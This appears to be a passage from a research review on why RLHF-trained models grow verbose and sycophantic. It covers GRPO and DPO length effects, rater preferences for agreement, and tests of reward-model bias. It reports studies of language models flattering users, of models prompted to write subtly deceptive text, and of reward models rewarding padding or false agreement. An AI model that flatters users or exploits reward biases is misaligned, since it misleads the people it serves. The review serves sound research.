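DPO can shorten answers when the labels favour brevity, so its objective does not always lengthen them. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter Chinese model sound less like a machine. The model wrote short essays of about 300 characters, and a language model picked the better one in each pair, choosing the shorter in 68% of the pairs where its verdict was consistent. After DPO on 240 of these pairs, the median essay fell from 237 characters to 75.

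These labels favored shorter responses about as strongly as MultiPref's favored longer ones, and response length fell sharply. The data can therefore determine whether responses get longer or shorter under an unmodified DPO loss. DPO's sum over token log-probabilities may still have made the drop steeper than the labels warranted.

Qian also tried 90 pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 30 characters. The median essay was still much shorter than the original median, at 121 characters in the paper's table and 170 in its text. Qian attributes this to the judge's liking for colloquial writing, which tends to be brief. A dataset balanced by length can still contain a length preference if another trait is correlated with length, as may have happened with Singhal and colleagues' RLCD data. Qian recovered part of the lost length by adding a loss term that also trained on the preferred essays.

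### Rewards for correct answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model with verifiable rewards and no SFT, and its answers lengthened steadily during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason, since long answers leave room for checking and backtracking. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposed that some of the growth came from a flaw in GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero.

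For a group of $G$ answers to one question, and leaving out a step that limits the size of updates, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \frac{A_i}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} w_{i,t}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage $A_i$ is how much better or worse the answer did than its group, and $w_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The flaw is the division by $|y_i|$. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long.

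Dividing by answer length gives short right answers more credit per token than long ones, but it also penalises long wrong answers less per token. Whether the division favours long or short answers overall depends on how often the model is right. On hard questions, where most answers are wrong, it should favour long ones.

So division by length can cause verbosity here, even though SimPO uses it to counter verbosity. The derivation of the policy gradient, the rule these algorithms use to raise expected reward, gives a sum over tokens with no division. PPO's formula doesn't contain the division either, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where dividing by length does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

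Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The second division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on competition mathematics with each version. At first, answers lengthened under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on test questions much shorter without hurting accuracy. Both runs used the same reward, so the objective must have caused some of the difference in length. Since two terms changed at once, the experiment does not show how much the length division contributed.

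Other evidence fits this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. In *R²PO* (2026), GRPO lengthened incorrect answers to school arithmetic questions from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. That test covered only 100 questions, so there can have been only a few incorrect answers to measure.

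### Separating useful reasoning from the flaw

Fixing the division does not always stop the growth. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus with a version of GRPO that weights every token equally, regardless of answer length. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) reports that the model's answers still grew from about 4,000 tokens to 14,000 in 100 training steps.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, compared GRPO with GSPO, a later algorithm that computes one probability ratio for a whole answer. They changed only the loss, keeping the model, data and reward the same. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. This is the clearest evidence here that an objective can affect length by itself, and that the effect can go either way. They attribute the shortening to GSPO's limit on update size, which discards more wrong answers than right ones,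 so the pull towards short right answers dominates.

Multiplying each answer's loss by its length to cancel GSPO's bias lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 2,611 tokens to 3,940. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school math competition, rose from 11.8% to 14.7%. A 30-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 6,757 tokens to 11,014, and its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.6%. At least some of the added length probably helped.

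Not all long reasoning is useful, though. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a method that rescales rewards to discourage needless length. The method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME answers from 13,213 tokens to 7,923 while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, compared with 57.1% for ordinary GRPO.

Training questions also affect answer length. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that GSPO shortened a model's answers when the model was trained on one set of image-based questions, but lengthened them after harder mathematics problems were added. Developers often discard questions that a model always gets right, because these give GRPO no training signal. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) argues that this removes the examples in which short reasoning is enough.

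Habits from hard questions can also spread to easy ones. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked questions for which every sampled answer was right. Answers to these questions grew longer even though their advantages were all zero, so they contributed nothing to GRPO's updates. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce another round of checking, became more common on both hard and easy questions, so training had changed how the model wrote in general. The habit may have existed before training, since Liu, Chen and colleagues found "wait" and "aha" in the mathematical answers of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero.

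GRPO does not always make answers longer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained with plain GRPO on questions about sound learned to skip its reasoning, and its answers shrank almost to nothing. When training used the paper's own reward for reasoning without its length penalty, length grew without limit.

Two causes of growth are mixed together in the original R1-Zero setting. The reward contains no term for length, but it can favour length indirectly because longer attempts may be more likely to succeed on hard problems. The loss also encourages longer responses, and researchers can change it without changing the reward. Most of these lengths measure working on mathematical problems, which is different from padding in a chat reply, since a model may reason for 8,000 tokens and then give the user a single number. The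 division by length in PPO code is more directly relevant to chat assistants, because developers have also used PPO with learned reward models, and some of the growth they blamed on those models may have come from the loss.

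## What human raters prefer

Researchers can test for annotator bias in the preference labels before any model is trained on them. Later papers on sycophancy usually start from the explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) that assistants flatter users partly because raters like it.

### Agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness data

Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (HH-RLHF), where crowdworkers had chosen the better reply. GPT-4 then compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The team used these comparisons to predict the crowdworkers' choices:

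$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they tie. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters, and $\sigma$ is the same curve that turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. The regression was Bayesian, so it began with an assumption about the weights (that most are close to zero) and produced a range of plausible values for each one.

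A model that predicted raters' choices from features of the replies was right on 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. When two replies were otherwise equal, no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer one by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

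A 56% chance of winning, six points above even, corresponds to a score lead of 0.24. Longer answers had almost the same lead in the WebGPT data, and a lead of that size can grow much larger in training.

A harder problem is that the feature doesn't separate sycophancy from appropriate tailoring. GPT-4 labelled which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", stated or implied. A reply that suggests a lentil stew to a vegetarian fits that description without being sycophantic. The regression does hold truthfulness fixed, but only as GPT-4 rated it, and many requests for help contain no false belief to agree with. The result therefore shows that raters liked replies that fitted the user, but not how much of that fit was unwarranted.

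Sharma and colleagues checked whether the result depended on particular data or features. They refitted the regression with a sixth of the pairs left out, and again with individual features hidden, and the pattern held. Hiding a feature shows the effect of not measuring a confounder of roughly that strength, but it can't rule out a stronger one. Length is an obvious candidate, because the features include conciseness, rigour and informativeness but not a word count.

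### Choosing between a correction and a convincing falsehood

A second test avoided some of these problems by using answers written for the test. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common false beliefs) and a podcast about health myths, and the rest came from GPT-4. For each misconception, a model wrote one paragraph correcting the user and another supporting the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up, choosing one paragraph over the other, for a total of 1,330 judgments.

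The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. (Difficulty here means how likely Claude 2 thought the claim was to be true.)

The false paragraphs had a considerable advantage. Sharma and colleagues prompted the model to deceive people subtly and used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts, but they did not select the corrections this way. Some of the "misconceptions" are also debatable. The hardest group includes the claim that processed and junk food has made human diets worse than they used to be, and they acknowledge that some statements on their list may be true.

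More importantly, the crowdworkers were not the people who supposedly held the mistaken beliefs, so a rater who picked the false paragraph had been fooled by it rather than pleased to be agreed with. The experiment tests whether non-experts can detect persuasive errors. If they can't, training on their choices could still reward sycophantic answers, but the remedy would be better-informed raters rather than raters less swayed by agreement.

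### When the user deserves agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, separated deserved from undeserved agreement by using a language model to grade replies in two steps. The model first labels each of the user's claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

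The reply "Yes, exactly" scores 6 whether the user correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain or wrongly says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The grader flags only the second case as inappropriate agreement. On 299 test replies, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

The team applied it to three sets of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on replies to their own messages, which usually come from two different models. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries pick one of four replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only conversations where the user made a claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. The gap in the table below is the share of pairs where the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus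 the share where it was less agreeable. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Tied | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable reply won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

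Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, which seems fair for Community Alignment. The gaps in the other two datasets look small partly because so many pairs tie. When the replies in those two datasets differed in how agreeable they were, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, about as often as the labels in the Stack data, an early RLHF dataset, favored the longer answer (59.6%).

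Whether they had good reason for that preference depends on the claim. The next table shows the gap in percentage points for some of the combinations the paper reports.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
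| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement nearly disappears when a moral claim is invalid, as one would hope from careful raters. In Community Alignment, it turns slightly negative for these claims and falls to −7.7 for unsupported claims that users make about themselves. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the preference for agreement is larger for invalid moral claims than for any other category in the table. This is the strongest candidate in these data for a clear case of annotator bias.

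The Arena voters were also judging replies to their own messages, which Lambert says is the arrangement practitioners worry about. Someone who has just described an argument with their sister, for example, may not want to hear the sister's side. Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. As the stakes of a claim rise from low to high, the gap grows from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrinks from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, where the crowdworkers were playing a role and presumably had less to lose.

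But the datasets differ in other ways. Arena's replies usually come from different models, so if the stronger model also agrees with users more, a gap would appear even if voters didn't care about agreement. To explain the pattern, though, this effect would have to be larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The label "invalid" is also least reliable for moral claims, since a voter who prefers the agreeing reply may think the grader is wrong about the quarrel with the sister.

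Some of the samples may also be small. The paper reports any combination with more than 100 cases, and a group of about that size, with half its pairs tied, would have a margin of error of about 13 points. With that margin, Arena's +23.4 would still differ from zero, but the other two figures in its row might not.

### Can deserved agreement teach undeserved agreement?

Raters' labels could cause sycophancy even if the raters don't like it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that when most claims in a dataset are valid, raters reward agreement because it is correct, but the model learns that agreement is rewarded in general.

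A reward model could plausibly overgeneralize raters' preference for agreement. To reproduce the 59% preference for the more agreeable reply in HH-RLHF, a model that can detect agreement but not whether a claim is true would score that reply about 0.35 higher. It would then give the same advantage to a reply that endorses an invalid moral claim, although raters showed hardly any preference there.

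The raters in this example judged correctly. The error comes from the reward model reducing "agrees with a true claim" to "agrees", so the example supports reward-model compression more than annotator bias as an explanation. How far it applies to real reward models depends on how well they can tell true claims from false ones. In Sharma and colleagues' regression, truthfulness also made replies more likely to be preferred, which suggests that the labels contain some information that could discourage false agreement, provided the reward model is able to use it.

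So preference data may still contribute to sycophancy even if raters' preference for agreement is small or mostly warranted. But this does change what a developer should fix, because asking raters to favor agreement less would achieve little if they already don't favor agreeing with bad claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest reweighting the data instead, so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. Training one model on the original pairs and another on reweighted pairs would also test the reply directly, which analyzing the labels can't do.

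### Comfort, hedging and accepted premises

Much of what people call sycophancy involves no claim that a grader could mark as correct or incorrect. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, their term for replies that protect the user's self-image too much. They looked for three behaviors in preference data: emotional validation ("You're right to feel this way"), indirectness (vague suggestions instead of clear advice) and acceptance of the user's framing. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply showed each one.

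Across 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, 38% of preferred replies and 33% of rejected ones offered emotional validation, while 58% of preferred replies and 54% of rejected ones were indirect. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, validation was rare (5% of preferred replies and 4% of rejected ones), but 47% of preferred replies were indirect, compared with 41% of rejected ones. Preferred replies did not accept the user's framing significantly more often than rejected ones in either sample.

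Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. The differences are statistically significant, but one of the three advice datasets, UltraFeedback, has labels from a language model, so the first sample does not measure only human preferences. On framing, raters showed no preference for replies that accept a bad premise, which is the behavior closest to the usual definition of sycophancy. Raters may prefer vague replies for reasons unrelated to the user's feelings, for example because such replies sound careful.

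These differences seem too small for annotator bias to be the complete explanation. In the same paper, 11 language models offered emotional validation in 72% of their answers to a separate set of advice questions, while people did so in 22% of theirs. A five-point difference between preferred and rejected replies cannot account for a 50-point gap between models and people unless something magnifies it or the models already tended to offer validation.

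Raters may not respond to all forms of flattery in the same way. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divided perceived sycophancy in chatbots into three parts. People thought worse of a chatbot when it seemed obsequious and better of it when it seemed excited, while uncritical agreement in itself neither improved nor worsened their impressions. A single measure of "agreeableness" in preference data could therefore average together traits that raters like and traits they dislike.

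### Choosing the longer answer

The evidence that people prefer longer answers is more consistent. MultiPref's annotators usually chose the longer answer when the lengths clearly differed. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI judges on multilingual answers, found a slight preference for length in both, a little stronger in people. The preference grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that some of those very long answers contained gibberish.

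On Chatbot Arena, this preference affected which models ranked highest. The organizers of the site, then called LMSYS, wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini did so well and why Claude ranked below its reputation. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they recalculated the rankings with controls for length and Markdown formatting, and the order changed. The method adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

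$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot d\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $d$ lists the differences in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ gives the weight of each difference. According to Arena, as the site is now called, the differences are in length, number of Markdown headers and number of lists. In the regression, $\gamma$ accounts for votes that follow style regardless of which model wrote the answer, and the ranking uses only the strengths.

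A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controlled for emotional tone and emoji. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Length had a weight of 0.238, about eight times that of Markdown headers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes similar controls for length and formatting on a rival leaderboard.

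These adjustments show that votes correlate with length even after accounting for differences between models, but they do not show that voters were wrong to choose longer answers. If longer answers tend to contain more useful information, the regression will attribute some of that usefulness to length and remove it from the ranking. Arena's organizers admit that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

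People may also care less about length than some AI judges do. In AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, a language model compares each assistant's answers with those of a fixed baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated which answer the judge would have chosen if both had been equally long. This adjustment raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which did not yet control for style, from 0.94 to 0.98. If Arena's voters had valued length as much as the AI judge did, removing its effect from AlpacaEval alone should have lowered the correlation. However, *PARIKSHA* found that people favored length slightly more than its AI judges did, so the comparison probably depends on the judge and the task.

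### Lawyers and reversed lengths

To find out whether length itself sways people, an experimenter has to vary the length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a memo or analysing a deposition, at three quality levels set by the prompt (excellent, good and intermediate). In 1,530 comparisons, practising lawyers chose the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time. That output was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so someone who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended quality levels far more often than the lawyers did.

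The team then invited lawyers back to judge pairs they had already seen, with the lengths reversed. The excellent output stayed the same, while Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the intermediate one 750, the new intermediate memo would have about 2,250. Across 300 judgments from 12 lawyers, the excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

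Yang and colleagues split the original preference into two parts with a simple model. Let $L$ be the advantage from being longer and $Q$ the advantage from everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points, which leaves $Q$ = 7.0 points. About two thirds of the excellent outputs' advantage above chance was thus associated with length. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the share not associated with length runs from about 6% to 57%.

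This is strong evidence that length, or something that comes with it, can outweigh a difference in quality even for experts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of padding. A model that has to write three times as many words will probably add points it left out of the short version, and a lawyer may reasonably value them. Yang and colleagues make the same caveat. None of these studies asked people to compare an answer with a version lengthened only by repetition and empty phrases, so it is still unknown how much of the human preference for length would remain if both answers contained the same information.

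Some of the lawyers may have used length as a shortcut in their original choices. They preferred the better output 64.0% of the time when the lengths differed least and 65.7% when they differed most, with no clear trend in between. If the content of the extra words had persuaded them, one might expect more extra words to have persuaded them more often. The lawyers also took a median of under two minutes per comparison, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the longer document may have helped them work that fast.

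## How reward models score longer or more agreeable rewrites

If reward-model compression contributes to these biases, a reward model should score a padded or more flattering version of an answer above the original even where people do not prefer it. Ordinary preference data are a poor test of this. Shen and colleagues had a reward model score 4,000 answers from an SFT model and found that scores rose strongly with length, but the same pattern would appear if the longer answers were better. Controlled pairs, each containing an answer and its padded or flattering rewrite, are a better test, provided that people judge the same pairs.

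### Rewriting an answer twice

Language models can create controlled pairs by rewriting an existing answer, but they rarely change only what the instruction mentions. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to rewrite a typo-filled film review that began with "It" so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and a reward model's score for the review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Taken at face value, the increase would mean that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

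Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT-4o restored the opening "It", the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had made no difference. For a long answer $y$, the same method measures the effect of length as

$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{long}(\text{short}(y))\big) - r\big(x, \text{short}(y)\big)$$

where $\text{short}(\cdot)$ and $\text{long}(\cdot)$ are the rewriter's shortened and lengthened versions. Both texts have now passed through the rewriter, so habits such as fixing typos cancel out in an average over many answers. Reber and colleagues prove this under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on which way it is rewriting, and they must affect the score separately from the feature under test.

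For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much larger when comparing existing long and short answers than when rewriting answers twice. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the cruder comparison. But their first assumption is doubtful for length. A model usually adds facts when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, so these changes depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't cancel. The method therefore measures the effect of length together with that of whatever the rewriter adds to lengthen the answer.

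### Reward models compared with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied double rewriting to five features, with 100 queries for each: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The queries for length were real one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, while those for sycophancy were invented questions containing an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote it again to remove the feature. Three people judged each pair of rewrites, as did four reward models trained on the Skywork preference collection and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

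Averaged over the five superficial features, the correlation between a feature and the choice of answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, but the gap varied widely by feature. Reward models chose the lengthened answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Reward models chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much. Reward models chose the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people, who chose it in about half the pairs.

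The length result is what compression predicts, and for agreement the predicted excess is missing.

People's figure for length is surprisingly low, since annotators comparing ordinary answers usually pick the longer one. With only 89 usable pairs, the 33.7% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which still leaves it well below 60.1%. The lengthened answers added some detail as well as padding. In the paper's example, a short sentence about exercise and heart health becomes a long one that mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. So people can like long answers in general and still dislike an adequate answer that someone has lengthened.

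Reward models and humans can have similar overall rates but choose differently on individual pairs. On the sycophancy pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 40.6% of the time, when two unrelated coin flips would disagree 50% of the time. This pair-by-pair comparison is less trustworthy than the overall rates, though, because the human majority is itself unreliable. The agreement figures that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three raters made the same choice on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three coin flips would match 25% of the time, although raters could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer.

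The sycophancy test is also mild. Whether modern art is lazy is a matter of opinion, and GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's view without going over the top. The finding therefore concerns only an agreeable tone, and a reward model could pass this test but still reward agreement with false claims.

The language-model judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. Developers now get many of their preference labels from language models, so those labels could introduce a preference for agreement even if human raters had none.

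Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to see whether the reward models' preference for length came from their training labels. When only one answer used a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. Length, however, had about the same correlation with the labels as with people's choices on the rewrites, where people leaned towards the shorter version. The reward models thus seem to have acquired a preference for length that the Skywork labels did not contain. This is the most direct evidence for compression so far, but it comes from one training collection, and two of the four models had also learned from other preference data that the team did not check.

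After further training on 1,000 pairs in which GPT-4o had lengthened the losing answer, the reward models chose longer rewrites less often, about 45% of the time, and their accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed. After similar training on 500 pairs to reduce sycophancy, the drop in their preference for agreeable rewrites was about 8 points, which is within the margin of error. Their disagreement with people rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, perhaps because there was no excess preference to correct.

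### Repetition, padding and information

A judge that prefers longer answers may be responding to the information in them rather than the number of words. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide an answer's quality, as a judge sees it, into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and tone, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to increase with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the question.

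In tests of this idea, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. An answer pasted three times, which added length but no information, won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers written to be detailed beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

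GPT-4 evidently wasn't judging by length alone. The split between desirability and information explains less than it appears to, because Hu and colleagues class irrelevant verbosity as a lack of desirability. They would therefore attribute any loss from padding to lower desirability and any win from an addition to more information. They also tested language-model judges, which need not behave like reward models. Still, their results suggest why rewrites are hard to interpret. If a reward model scores an answer higher for mentioning cortisol and 30 minutes a day, and people find these details tiresome, its scores differ from people's preferences about how much information an answer needs, and it may not be responding to length as such.

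### Removing one direction from a reward model

School arithmetic avoids some of this difficulty because extra explanation cannot make a correct answer more correct. *One Bias After Another* had Llama 3.1 8B produce three answers to each of a set of questions from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems: a wrong answer averaging 184 words, a right answer averaging 171, and a padded version of the right answer averaging 477. The researchers then counted how often each of five reward models scored the right answer, with and without padding, above the wrong one. Padding should not change that count.

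They also tried to remove the effect of length from inside the models. Let $h$ be the activations from which a reward model's last layer computes the score. Subtracting the average activations for short right answers from the average for padded ones gives a direction, $p$, scaled to length one. The correction deletes whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the right answer beat the wrong one, before and after this correction.

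| Reward model | Short right answer | Padded right answer | Short, after correction | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, and it scored padded answers above unpadded ones. The four newer models scored padded answers lower. AllenAI-Llama's success rate fell by 25 points when the right answer was padded, so it often scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, and they seem to have overcorrected.

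Some of that penalty may be justified. An 8-billion-parameter model can introduce repetition or small errors when it stretches a solution to nearly three times its length. These answers went through only one rewrite, so such side effects do not cancel out.

The newer models do not penalize length everywhere. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark, their scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but those figures mix answers to different prompts. Among 64 answers to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured in their 2023 reward models. The comparison is rough because the prompts and answers differed.

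The correction narrowed the score gap between short and padded answers for every model, though only slightly for Skywork-Llama. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell by less than one percentage point. Much of these models' response to length therefore lies along one direction that researchers can find and remove.

Agreement proved harder to remove. In a tougher test than the one with opinions about art, the researchers used multiple-choice questions for which the reward model already scored the right option highest. They then added a line to the prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The five models favoured the suggested answer in 24% (Skywork-Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. The test has no human figure for comparison, so it can't show that the reward models favour agreement more than their labellers did. It also didn't include a line that mentioned the wrong answer without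 endorsing it.

Deleting an "agreement" direction reduced both harmful and helpful agreement. On BigBench questions, Skywork-Qwen 8B accepted wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the deletion and 16.0% after. When the model had been wrong and the user suggested the right answer, its acceptance rate also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On arithmetic questions, the deletion made AllenAI-Llama worse on both measures.

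The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the reward models' activations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.84 to 1.00 at separating padded answers from short ones, but only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. The reward models may therefore represent agreement without clearly representing whether the user is right, so training on labels that reward justified agreement could lead them to reward unjustified agreement too. Skywork-Qwen 8B must distinguish the two to some extent, though, because it picked the right answer 96% of the time when the user suggested it and followed wrong suggestions only 24% of the time.

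These results don't show where either preference came from. A crude shortcut would probably produce a single direction for length, but a reward model that accurately copied its labellers' preference for long answers could have the same direction. The reversal of the preference for length between the old model and the newer ones is more informative. All five models reduce an answer to one number, so having a single score cannot by itself explain why a reward model favours length, and the training data must matter too.

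### What a single score leaves out

There are good theoretical reasons to expect a single score to lose information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula on unlimited data, with all pairs equally likely, ranks answers by their Borda count:

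$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is its size. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others. It measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly they prefer it.

Suppose three out of five raters find an extra section slightly useful (+1) and the other two find it a serious nuisance (−4). The average value is −1, so the section does harm overall. But the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those choices scores it 0.41 higher than the shorter one. The comparisons record which answer each rater prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always identify the answer with the higher average value from comparisons alone.

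They tested a practical case with Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, in which some labels record which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving dangerous help, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the dangerous reply above the safe one 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both sets of labels did so 25.1% of the time. They then trained models on the combined labels to predict a range of scores for each reply, and judged replies by the bottom of that range. One of these models preferred the dangerous reply 13.4% of the time, while its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower. The combined labels therefore contained some information that the single score had averaged out.

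Hidden context explains how a reward model's score can misrepresent what people want, but a bias towards length or agreement must have some further cause. If most raters slightly preferred brevity, hidden context would raise the scores of short answers just as readily.

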